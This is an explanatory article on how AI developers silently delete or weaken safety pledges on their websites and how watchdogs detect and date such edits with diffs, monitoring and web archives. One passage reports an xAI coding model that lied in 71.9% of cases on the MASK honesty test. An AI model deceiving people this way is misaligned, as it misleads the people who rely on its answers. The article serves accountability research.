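# Silent removals and unannounced edits of safety pledges on AI developers' websites

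## What a silent edit is and where developers keep their pledges

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deleted from its website a list of safety commitments it had made at the White House in July 2023. It did not announce the deletion, and the public learned of it from an outside group that tracks changes to such pages.

AI developers, the companies that build and train AI models, publish many safety pledges, mostly on their own web pages. A safety pledge is a public statement that the developer will or will not do something for the sake of safety. For example, a developer might pledge to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, or not to let customers use the model to build weapons. A silent edit is a change to a published pledge that the developer did not announce or mark at the time.

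An edit to a pledge is silent if the developer does not announce or note it at the time, whatever the edit's size. Moving a comma without leaving a note is therefore a silent edit, while dropping a major promise with an announcement is not. An edit is still silent if the developer explains it to a reporter a week later. Edits that matter, whether silent or not, are called material changes, meaning that they alter what the developer must do, when it must do it, or which models the pledge covers. A silent edit is also different from a broken promise, because a developer can break a pledge without changing the page, or delete a pledge and still do what it had promised.

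### Five kinds of page

A developer's transparency page lists its commitments and reports what it does to meet them. It is the easiest page to change, because whoever runs the website can alter it, usually without any formal procedure, and it binds only the developer. On much of the page, the developer repeats promises it made elsewhere, to a government or at a summit, and says they still hold. Deleting an entry leaves the original promise in place but removes what may be the only public sign that the developer still means to keep it.

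A safety framework is a more formal document, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Frameworks contain some of the most serious promises, with nine of the twelve developers setting conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development. All twelve also provide for revising the framework, so a new version is not suspicious in itself. People senior to the web team often control revisions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for example, the board of directors approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board. A framework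 binds the developer, and it is the only kind of page that new AI laws address directly, since California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Usage policies are rules on what customers may not do with a developer's models. Although they are written to bind customers, they also count as safety pledges, because a developer that bans, say, weapons development is also publicly stating what business it will refuse. Relaxing the rule frees both the customers and the developer. The developer can do this alone, and the customers who gain from the change have little reason to complain.

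Mission and values statements are the vaguest of the five and the hardest to enforce. A developer that breaks one posted on its website risks little beyond its reputation, and management can reword it at will. A company may also have written its mission into its founding legal documents, where changing it normally requires a formal vote and a filing with the state. The two versions can come to differ over time, so anyone who reports that a company has changed its mission needs to say which one they mean.

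Terms of service are a contract that binds both the developer and its users. The developer drafts them and normally reserves the right to amend them, within the limits of consumer law. Most of a typical contract has nothing to do with safety, but it often includes promises about how the company will handle users' data.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Several of the best-known cases concern promises that developers first made to governments. The oldest set dates from July 2023. Its primary text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments and no signatures. The administration named the seven companies in a separate fact sheet: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That fact sheet survives as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws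 and policy documents.

The first commitment is to red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find out how it fails. The companies agreed to use both their own staff and outsiders, and to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, to hacking, to a model's capacity to copy itself, and to bias. They also agreed to:

- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
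- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model;
- reward outsiders who find flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to tell AI-generated sound and images from real ones;
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and limitations;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

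Some of these pledges are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report for a new model, but almost any budget could fit a pledge to "prioritize research".

Two clauses near the top of the text matter more for judging later edits than most of the eight items. One limits any commitment that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every large model released since, but if it means the day of release, a company owes no red-teaming or report for a model slightly behind its rivals' best.

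The other clause sets the duration. Companies "intend" the commitments "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text has no expiry date or procedure for leaving, and a change of president does not end the commitments. But "intend" is weaker than "will", and nobody defined which country's regulations count or how much overlap is substantial. A developer that deletes the commitments can try to argue that a later law has replaced them, but if it deletes them silently, it has not made that argument.

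In September 2023 the White House announced commitments from a second group of companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The two groups signed different documents, though news reports often treat them as having signed the same one. The later list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same eight headings and the same duration clause, but it defines its scope relative to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This is stricter for a company behind the frontier, because it covers each new model that surpasses the company's own previous best. Other changes loosen the text. The red-teaming topics now apply "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing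 must be consistent with privacy law, regulations and the company's existing contracts.

Someone who compares Nvidia's version with the July text could mistake its original qualifiers for later dilution. The right baseline for assessing a suspected edit is the list that the company itself signed.

### Seoul, and the newer sets

The cases also depend on a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text and lists the first sixteen signatories. These were all seven companies from July 2023, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

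Each of the sixteen signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk under the threshold. Ten of the sixteen appear in METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks. The other six may have broken their promise to publish, but that would not be a silent edit, because there would be no published framework to change.

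Two further passages in the Seoul commitments bear on silent edits. In the first, the signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices that matches the eight White House commitments item for item, in less detail. A company that signed both sets and then takes the White House list off its website has therefore still promised much the same things in Seoul. In the second, the signatories accepted that their approaches might evolve, and said that when this happened they would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Neither White House list from 2023 includes a similar promise. A silent material change to a signatory's safety framework is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, whatever the merits of the new wording. That promise covers only how companies assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models, so it probably would not apply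 to a reworded mission statement.

The newest American set of pledges is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its four voluntary steps include "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the results. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both earlier sets, are not among the six companies.

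On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord a statement of principles and Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Duball calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

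The accord originally had no dates. The White House added them in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

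In the same week, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" in Britain, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Developers are still making new pledges that they might later edit.

### Five types of silent edit

Silent edits come in five types, which can overlap in a single case.

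1. Deletion of a pledge. The page stays up and one promise disappears from it, as when Anthropic removed the White House commitments.
2. Weaker wording. The promise stays and shrinks. If a company bound by the July 2023 list quietly added the September phrase "where relevant" to its red-teaming pledge, that would be an edit of this type.
3. Removal of a whole page. The address that held a developer's commitments now leads to an error message or to the home page.
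4. A new document in place of an old one. In February 2025 Google published new AI principles, and the promise in its 2018 principles not to build AI for weapons was gone.
5. A published revision whose summary leaves out a change. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, its list of changes did not mention that it had narrowed a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models with additional training), as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler pointed out.

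The first two types are the easiest to establish, because a reader can compare two versions of the same page. A replacement document is harder to check, because its structure may be so different that every line counts as new. The reader then has to look for each old promise in the new text.

The last type counts as silent under the definition because the developer did not announce or mark the change in question, and a reader who trusts the summary will not look for what it omits. People may dispute this, since the developer announced a revision and published the full text, and so hid nothing in the strict sense. No summary can list every altered comma, so an omission is a fair ground for complaint only when the missing change is material.

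### Why the web page matters

No public register records which safety pledges a developer currently stands by, and the available copies are scattered. The two White House lists from 2023 are on an archived copy of the Biden administration's website, which shows what companies agreed to then but not what they accept today. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, collected in September 2024, carries a warning that the original may have changed since. The September 2026 accord appeared in a post on Truth Social, the president's social network, and its deadlines appeared in a statement on X.

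The best-kept of these records is the official Seoul page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its dated update log has an entry for 7 February 2025 noting that more organisations had joined. This is roughly the opposite of a silent edit, and it takes the publisher one line of text. But the log only covers changes to the government's own page, so it would not show whether a signatory had rewritten its safety framework.

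Asking the companies is slow. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, published emails in which researchers asked Amazon's press office in December 2024 for a statement on its voluntary AI commitments by 16 January. A communications manager replied that the company was still waiting on information because of unexpected absences.

The only current statement of a developer's safety pledges is often a page on its own website. The developer can rewrite that page in minutes, and the earlier wording then disappears from public view unless somebody has kept a copy.

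## How to watch a page and compare its versions

Finding a silent edit requires copies of the page from before and after the edit. Nobody knows in advance which page will change, so watchdogs (outside groups and people who track what developers promise and do) use a program to copy many pages on a schedule and compare each copy with the last. This method was in use before AI developers made these pledges. Willison's *TOSBack* described a site, run in 2009 by the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that tracked 44 policy documents from various websites and highlighted the changes.

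### The procedure

1. List the pages to watch. Start with the safety frameworks of the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. For each company, add the transparency page, usage policy, terms of service and mission statement.
2. Fetch every page on a fixed schedule, and store it whole, with the date and time.
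3. Extract the text that matters, leaving out menus, banners and footers.
4. Compare the text with the last stored version. The result is a diff, which shows the words that the developer deleted and added.
5. Filter out the noise, meaning differences in spacing, rotating links to news items and the like.
6. Have a person read what remains, along with the paragraphs around it.
7. Record each change: the address, both wordings, the time of the last copy with the old wording and of the first with the new, and whether the developer announced anything. Small changes belong in the record too, since several of them can add up to a large one.

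The list needs regular updating because developers publish new documents alongside the old ones. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the new document is much thinner and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. A program monitoring only the older policy would not have raised an alert.

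Extracting only the relevant part of a page before comparing versions prevents most false alerts. Open Terms Archive, a public project that records changes to the terms of online services, asks contributors to write a short entry for each document, giving the address to fetch and the part of the page to keep. In a sample entry for Facebook's terms of service, that part is an element called "main_content", so a new menu or banner elsewhere on the page causes no alert. But if Facebook renames the element in a redesign, the program will find no text.

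A page's own date line is worth storing separately, though many people would filter it out as noise. For example, Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments has carried the line "Last updated July 23, 2026". If the date changes but the extracted text doesn't, the program may have missed the part that changed. A change in the text without a new date means the developer edited the page without marking the edit.

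### How a diff works

A diff program looks for the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. It marks the remaining words in the old text as deleted and the remaining words in the new text as added.

Suppose that a developer's page contains the sentence "We will test every model before release", and that one day the sentence has become "We may test major models before release". (The example is invented.) Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old sentence and the first j words of the new one. The program works it out from shorter pieces:

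- L(i, j) = 0 if i or j is 0.
- L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if word i of the old sentence is the same as word j of the new one.
- L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1) if the two words differ.

The second rule keeps a matching pair of words and adds one to the best result for everything before them. The third applies when the last two words differ. They cannot both belong to the common series as its final word, so the program tries leaving out each in turn and keeps the better result. Filling in a table row by row gives every value:

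| | We | may | test | major | models | before | release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| will | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| test | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| every | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| release | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right cell shows that the sentences have four words in common. Each sentence has seven words, so there are 7 − 4 = 3 deletions and 3 additions. By tracing the path back from that cell to the top left, the program finds that the common words are "We", "test", "before" and "release". It can then display the change, here with a minus sign for deletions and a plus sign for additions:

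We [−will] [+may] test [−every model] [+major models] before release

The old sentence requires the developer to test everything it releases. In the new one, the word "may" alone removes that obligation, because it only gives permission. The developer can test nothing and still keep its pledge. The other changes narrow the pledge further, and nobody has defined "major".

In a framework of 5,000 words, these three deletions would be 0.06% of the text, so a filter that ignores small changes would miss the kind of edit a watchdog is looking for. Large diffs can be harmless. A common subsequence has to keep its order, so if a developer moves a paragraph from the top of a page to the bottom, the program typically reports the whole paragraph as deleted in one place and added in another. Before reporting that a pledge has been removed, the reader should search for its key words in the new version.

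Many diff tools compare whole lines by default. A paragraph on a web page is often a single line, so these tools mark the entire paragraph as different when one word changes. A second, word-by-word comparison of the marked paragraphs shows which words changed.

### How often to check

If an edit is equally likely at any moment, the average delay before a program detects it is half the interval between checks. With two checks a day, the delay averages six hours and never exceeds twelve. With one check a week, it averages three and a half days.

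A few days' delay may not matter for a pledge that stays deleted for years, but frequent checks are more likely to catch temporary edits. If a developer rewords a page and restores it a day later, a weekly check has only a one in seven chance of catching the temporary wording. Frequent checks also date an edit more precisely, sometimes enough to show whether a developer dropped a promise before or after it released a model that would have broken it.

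Frequent checks produce false alarms, and people who get mostly false alarms stop reading carefully after a few months. Open Terms Archive's current collection for generative AI contains 56 documents and checks them twice a day, which makes 112 comparisons a day. If 2% of these showed a difference for a spurious reason, such as a page that loaded only in part, the watchdog would get about two false alerts a day, or 800 a year. If each document really changed four times a year, there would be 224 true alerts, and roughly four alerts in five would be false.

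A simple remedy is to fetch the page again an hour later and raise an alert only if the difference is still there. If the faults are independent, the false alarm rate drops from 2% to 0.04%, or about one false alert every three weeks. Faults with a lasting cause, such as a redesigned page, will still trigger false alerts.

Automatic ratings of importance also need checking. The commercial tracker ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and grades each change. When xAI replaced its name with "SpaceXSI" in its terms of service, the observatory graded the change "high". A company's name can matter a good deal in a contract, but changing it doesn't withdraw a safety pledge. The observatory graded a new date on the privacy policy of Cursor, a coding tool, "medium", the same grade it gave Anthropic's restructuring of its usage policy in November 2026.

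Language models can help here because they can tell a new date from a lost obligation, which a filter based on length cannot do. Open Terms Archive lists a project called Terms Watch that uses the archive's data to publish AI-generated summaries of changes to terms. But a summary can leave out the one word that matters, and if a model wrongly dismisses a change, nobody sees the mistake. It is safer for the model to rank alerts than to discard them, and for a person to read the diff for the top ones and for a random sample of the rest.

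### Where monitoring fails

A false alarm at least gets someone's attention. The worse failures are those in which the page changes and the program reports nothing.

Expandable lists can leave a stored copy incomplete. Many pages put details under headings that open when a reader clicks on them. If the hidden text is already in the page's code, the program stores it with everything else. But on some pages the browser requests the text only after the click, so the stored copy contains the headings without the promises under them.

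Pages built by scripts cause a similar problem. The server sends an almost empty page, and a script in the reader's browser fills it in. A simple program stores the almost empty page every day, finds no change and raises no alert, perhaps for years. A program that runs a full browser and opens every list avoids this. Whoever sets it up should also pick a sentence from the middle of each live page and check that the stored copy contains it.

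Changes to PDFs are easy to miss because a developer can replace the file without changing its address or the page that links to it. The program therefore has to fetch the PDF itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project, described such a case on the forum LessWrong. In early 2025, he found that OpenAI had quietly changed its o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, both on the web and in the PDF. In the new PDF, OpenAI acknowledged that outside red-teamers had tested a nearly final version of the model, not the one it released.

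OpenAI (2024) left the web page's date at 5 December 2024. A footnote in the PDF dated the new section to 19 December, but Johnston found from archived copies that the section first appeared in the PDF between 6 and 7 January. OpenAI may have written it in December and uploaded it later. The edit withdrew no promise and made the card more accurate, but anyone who relied on OpenAI's dates would have got the timing of the edit wrong.

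Developers also move and rename pages. People of Color in Tech (2025), reporting on The Midas Project's discovery, noted that the page from which Anthropic deleted its White House commitments is called "Transparency Hub" and was formerly "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". When an address changes, the old one may lead to the new page, the home page or an error message. A program that skips errors will stop monitoring the page without an alert. It should send one so that a person can check whether the developer moved the page or removed it.

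Some websites show different text to visitors from different countries. A program on a German server may receive the European version of a policy and miss a change to the American one. If the watchdog later moves the program to another country, every regional difference will look like a new edit. Each record should therefore include the location and language of the capture, and comparisons should use captures from the same place.

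### Watchtower and Open Terms Archive

The Midas Project's Watchtower is a public dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher describes a violation by xAI, whose August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and the company argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. The framework's wording had not changed, so a diff would not have revealed the violation. Finding it required comparing the policy with the test results.

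Watchtower's staff also put questions to the companies. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material gain in performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the evaluations of the earlier model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations, which had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

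The Midas Project accepts no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders. In an early appeal on the funding site Manifund, Johnston wrote that its largest institutional grant was $31,000 and that its bank balance and pending grants totaled about $50,000.

The group has strong views on what companies should do, and its published analyses contain judgments as well as records. When Johnston launched a separate report card in February 2025 grading the safety frameworks promised at Seoul, he told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take". Watchtower's analyses call for the same caution. Anyone with both versions of a policy can check that a sentence has disappeared, but whether the company broke the policy may depend on a disputed reading of it.

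Open Terms Archive is closer to a plain record. It publishes the texts it tracks in collections, including one of 683 documents that comes partly from TOSBack. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, created the first collection for generative AI to see how AI services adapted to draft laws. Volunteers later took over that collection, which stopped tracking on 1 December 2025, three weeks after Open Terms Archive's current collection began.

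| | First collection | Current collection |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 48 | 12 |
| Documents | 141 | 56 |
| Jurisdictions | European Union, China | European Union |
| Tracking began | 26 September 2023 | 11 November 2025 |
| Tracking ended | 1 December 2025 | still running |
| Server | London | Bremen, Germany |
| Checks | twice a day | twice a day |

The current collection is much smaller, so the record for many services may stop in December 2025. Comparing texts from the two collections also requires care, because the server changed from one in Britain to one in Germany.

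The current collection is meant for analysing how providers "regulate the use of their products", which fits usage policies and terms of service better than safety frameworks or mission statements. But Open Terms Archive's *Collections* invites people to start a new collection if none suits them, so a watchdog could build one for safety pledges without writing its own software.

### Changes that never appear on a page

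A developer can also change a rule it never published, in which case outsiders can look only at how its models behave. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that records what models refuse to write.

They started from 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on censorship of the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia pages on these topics and translated them into Chinese. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so that a refusal would probably be due to the subject and not the style. They used the same version of each page throughout, because otherwise an edit on Wikipedia could look like a change in the model.

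Every two weeks, AI Watchman asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each page, then searched the answers for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat". Every week, it also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful content. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The filter flagged 2.4%. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, so the method detected a publicly known change.

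It also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no such rise for GPT-5 or the filter. In the week of 2 September, when Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards.

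The percentages make small page counts sound dramatic, because the researchers kept at most ten pages per topic. The rise on Israel amounts to four pages or fewer, and GPT-5's 20% on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

A model's answers also vary by chance. To test this, the researchers repeated some requests to GPT-4.1 100 times. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Abortion" outright 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. A single request per page can therefore miss a page that the model usually refuses. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. The repeated requests only partly support this, because they were all made after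 the rise and nobody had run the same test in August.

Even a real increase does not prove that OpenAI changed a policy. The researchers say they cannot rule out chance or another system update. The model behind a name can also change. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one of Mistral's models to a different model. Together AI had announced this publicly, but a customer who missed the announcement would have seen only different answers. A sudden shift in refusals is a good reason to compare versions of the developer's usage policy, but it is not by itself evidence of a silent edit.

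AI Watchman's count of refusals also misses some changes in behaviour. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan. By April it answered with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman does not count such a substitution as a refusal, so on its graphs the model would appear to have become more open. The researchers built classifiers to find evasive answers, but people had to check hundreds of candidates by hand, and the team left the classifiers out of the regular system.

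Cost is the other obstacle. A single round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5, so testing all three weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300. Repeating every request 100 times, as in the abortion test, would raise that to more than $1 million. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that policymakers and the public need this kind of monitoring to understand and influence how AI systems affect politics. Metaxa is also one of AI Watchman's authors. Fetching a few dozen web pages twice a day costs almost nothing by comparison, so a watchdog with little money should begin with the pages.

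## How to prove what a page said and when

Monitoring helps only with pages somebody was already watching. For other pages, the usual evidence is the Wayback Machine, a public collection of stored web pages run by the nonprofit Internet Archive. It goes back to 1996 and held more than 900 billion pages by January 2025, according to Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*.

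### How the Wayback Machine makes a capture

A capture usually starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, by Aturban, Klein and colleagues, describes how the crawler takes an address from a queue, requests the page, saves the server's response in an archive file, and adds any new links it finds to the queue. It therefore tends to miss pages that nothing links to.

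Anyone can also request a capture with Save Page Now, which stores one page once and does not schedule further visits, according to the Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*. A page appears in the public collection 3 to 10 hours after the crawl.

Each capture's address contains a 14-digit timestamp giving the year, month, day, hour, minute and second. For example, 20260314032000 means 03:20:00 on 14 March 2026. The timestamp is in Universal Time, so a reader can date an edit to the wrong day. In San Francisco, where several AI developers have their offices, it was still 20:20 on 13 March.

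The timestamp shows when the crawler received the file, not when the developer wrote the text or first put it online, which could have been an hour or three years earlier. It also does not prove that every visitor saw the same text, because a server can send different versions to different countries or to a crawler.

### Why one archived page can have several dates

A web page is rarely a single file. Aturban and colleagues cite a median of 76 requests to build a page on a desktop computer, for files such as images, scripts and style sheets. The Wayback Machine stores each file with its own timestamp. When someone opens a capture, it loads the main file and adds the copy of each other file stored closest in time. In one example from Aturban and colleagues, the crawler stored the main file at 09:49:08 and the logo at 09:52:15.

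A three-minute gap between the capture of a page and the capture of its files seldom matters, but the gap can be years, because crawlers do not fetch slow-changing files again for every page that uses them. The journalist Craig Silverman opened an October 2021 capture of a New York Times corporate page and found that its main photo came from a capture only eight days old.

*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) explains that part of an archived page can be saved much later than the rest and still be right, as long as it didn't change in between. If it did change, it can be wrong even when the gap was only seconds.

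For safety pledges, the date of the main file usually matters most, because that file contains the body text of a typical page. The Internet Archive states in its standard affidavit, which lawyers filed in one case as *Exhibit 1009 eTrex webpage affidavit*, that the date applies to the main file and not to linked images. If a script loads the text from somewhere else, the main file's date is not enough. The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Playback… now with Timestamps!* (2017) describes the "About this capture" link, which lists the timestamps of images, scripts, style sheets and frames. A reader can use that list to check whether any of them supplied the pledge.

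Following a link inside a capture can also lead to a page from the wrong date. If the archive has no copy of the linked page from that day, it shows the one nearest in date, and if it has no copy at all, it may fetch the live page. The 14-digit timestamp in the address therefore needs checking after every click.

### Dating an edit by brackets

An archive can show that an edit happened between the last capture with the old text and the first capture without it, but it almost never records the moment of the edit. Each additional copy from between those two captures narrows the range.

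Suppose that a developer's page once contained the sentence "An outside group will test every model before we release it", and that the sentence is now gone. (The example is invented, and all times are Universal Time.) A search turns up four copies:

| Copy | Time | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | 2 March 2026, 09:15 | present |
| Second archive | 9 March 2026, 16:40 | present |
| Search engine's cache | 14 March 2026, 03:20 | absent |
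| Wayback Machine | 23 March 2026, 11:05 | absent |

The two Wayback Machine captures alone place the change within a window of just over 21 days. The second archive's capture moves the start of that window to 9 March, which shortens it to less than 14 days. The search engine's cached copy, saved when the engine last visited the page, moves the end to 14 March, leaving a window of 4 days, 10 hours and 40 minutes.

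Whether that is precise enough depends on the question. If the developer released an untested model on 5 March, the pledge was still on the page, and if it released the model on 16 March, the pledge was already gone. For a release on 12 March, the copies cannot show whether the release or the removal came first, so a report should give the full range of possible removal dates instead of guessing one.

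Google withdrew public access to its cached pages in 2024, so a cached copy now helps mainly if somebody saved it at the time. Other archives are more likely to help. The Library of Congress runs one that uses the same 14-digit format, as its *Tips on Searching the Web Archive* explains.

A researcher can find an edit among hundreds of captures by opening the middle one, checking whether the sentence is there, and repeating with the half that must contain the edit. With 200 captures, eight checks are enough to find the two consecutive captures between which the text changed. This method is reliable only if the text changed once. If the developer removed a pledge, restored it and removed it again, the search can miss some of those edits. The Wayback Machine's Changes tool helps here by shading captures that may differ a lot and showing any two side by side.

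A sentence can also be missing because the capture is incomplete. Captures can miss text for the same reasons monitoring programs do, such as when a list loads only after a click. If the next capture has the sentence again, one capture without it is weak evidence of removal.

The colours on the Wayback Machine's calendar help narrow down when a developer removed a whole page. Blue marks a normal capture, green a redirect to another address, orange an error such as "page not found", and red a server fault. The removal happened between the last blue dot and the first lasting run of green or orange. A single red dot probably means only that the server was down.

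### Testing a "last updated" date

Many pages carry their own date, but it is an unreliable substitute for a bracket. The developer controls it, and it can be wrong without any intent to deceive. Someone may edit the text and forget to change the date, or may date the text when it is approved and upload it weeks later. Both may have happened with OpenAI's o1 system card. On other sites, software writes a new date whenever anyone rebuilds the page, even if no word has changed.

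Comparing the captures on either side of the stated date shows whether that date is plausible. It is plausible if the pledge disappears between them. If a capture from after the stated date still shows the pledge, the developer made the edit later than the page indicates. The page's content can also show that a date is false. For example, a page dated 1 March cannot have included, on that day, the test results of a model that the developer finished in April.

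Dates in a page's code need the same caution. The code of Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) gives a publication time of 18:08 on 5 June 2026 and a modification time about 16 minutes earlier, at 17:51. An editor probably finished the article and scheduled it for later. A "modified" date therefore doesn't always mean that the page changed after publication.

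### Where the record has gaps

A missing capture often has an ordinary explanation. The crawler may not have known about the page, or the page may have required a password. A site can also use a file called robots.txt to list the parts that crawlers should avoid.

Removal at the site owner's request is more troubling for anyone checking a pledge, because it can hide existing captures. The owner emails the Internet Archive the page addresses, the period to exclude and the period when they controlled the site. Staff review the request but don't guarantee approval. A developer could make such a request after a critical report appears, so it is safer to save a copy of any important capture before contacting the developer.

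An attack on the Internet Archive on 9 October 2024 caused another gap. The Wayback Machine came back on 13 October, at first read-only. Save Page Now returned on 4 November, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is fully back in action* (2024), and the archive then began adding pages it had stored since the attack. A long interval between captures around those weeks is therefore not evidence that a developer was hiding anything.

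The Wayback Machine began capturing some sites much less often in 2025. *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* (Deck and Tameez, 2025) reports 1.2 million captures of 100 news homepages between 1 January and 15 May, but only 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October, a fall of 87%. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, blamed a breakdown in some archiving projects in May, according to Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine's Snapshotting Breakdown*.

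The fall took the average homepage from about 89 captures a day to about 11, which is still enough to date an edit to within a few hours. But some sites may have almost none, and crawlers visit a developer's policy page far less often than a newspaper's homepage.

Since then, publishers have started blocking the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will use it to collect their articles as training data. The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today's owner were among the first. Wired counted 241 sites, according to Lozo's *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s* (April 2026), and by June Techdirt's headline figure was 340 local news outlets. Graham defended the archive in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), and the Internet Archive quoted him calling the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded".

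The blockers that these reports name are news publishers and Reddit, not AI developers. Archived copies of OpenAI's site were good enough in January 2025 to date an edit to within a day. That could change at any time, so the position needs checking for each site:

- Look at the calendar for the page and note the most recent blue dot.
- Try Save Page Now and see whether the new capture contains the text.
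- Read the site's robots.txt file.
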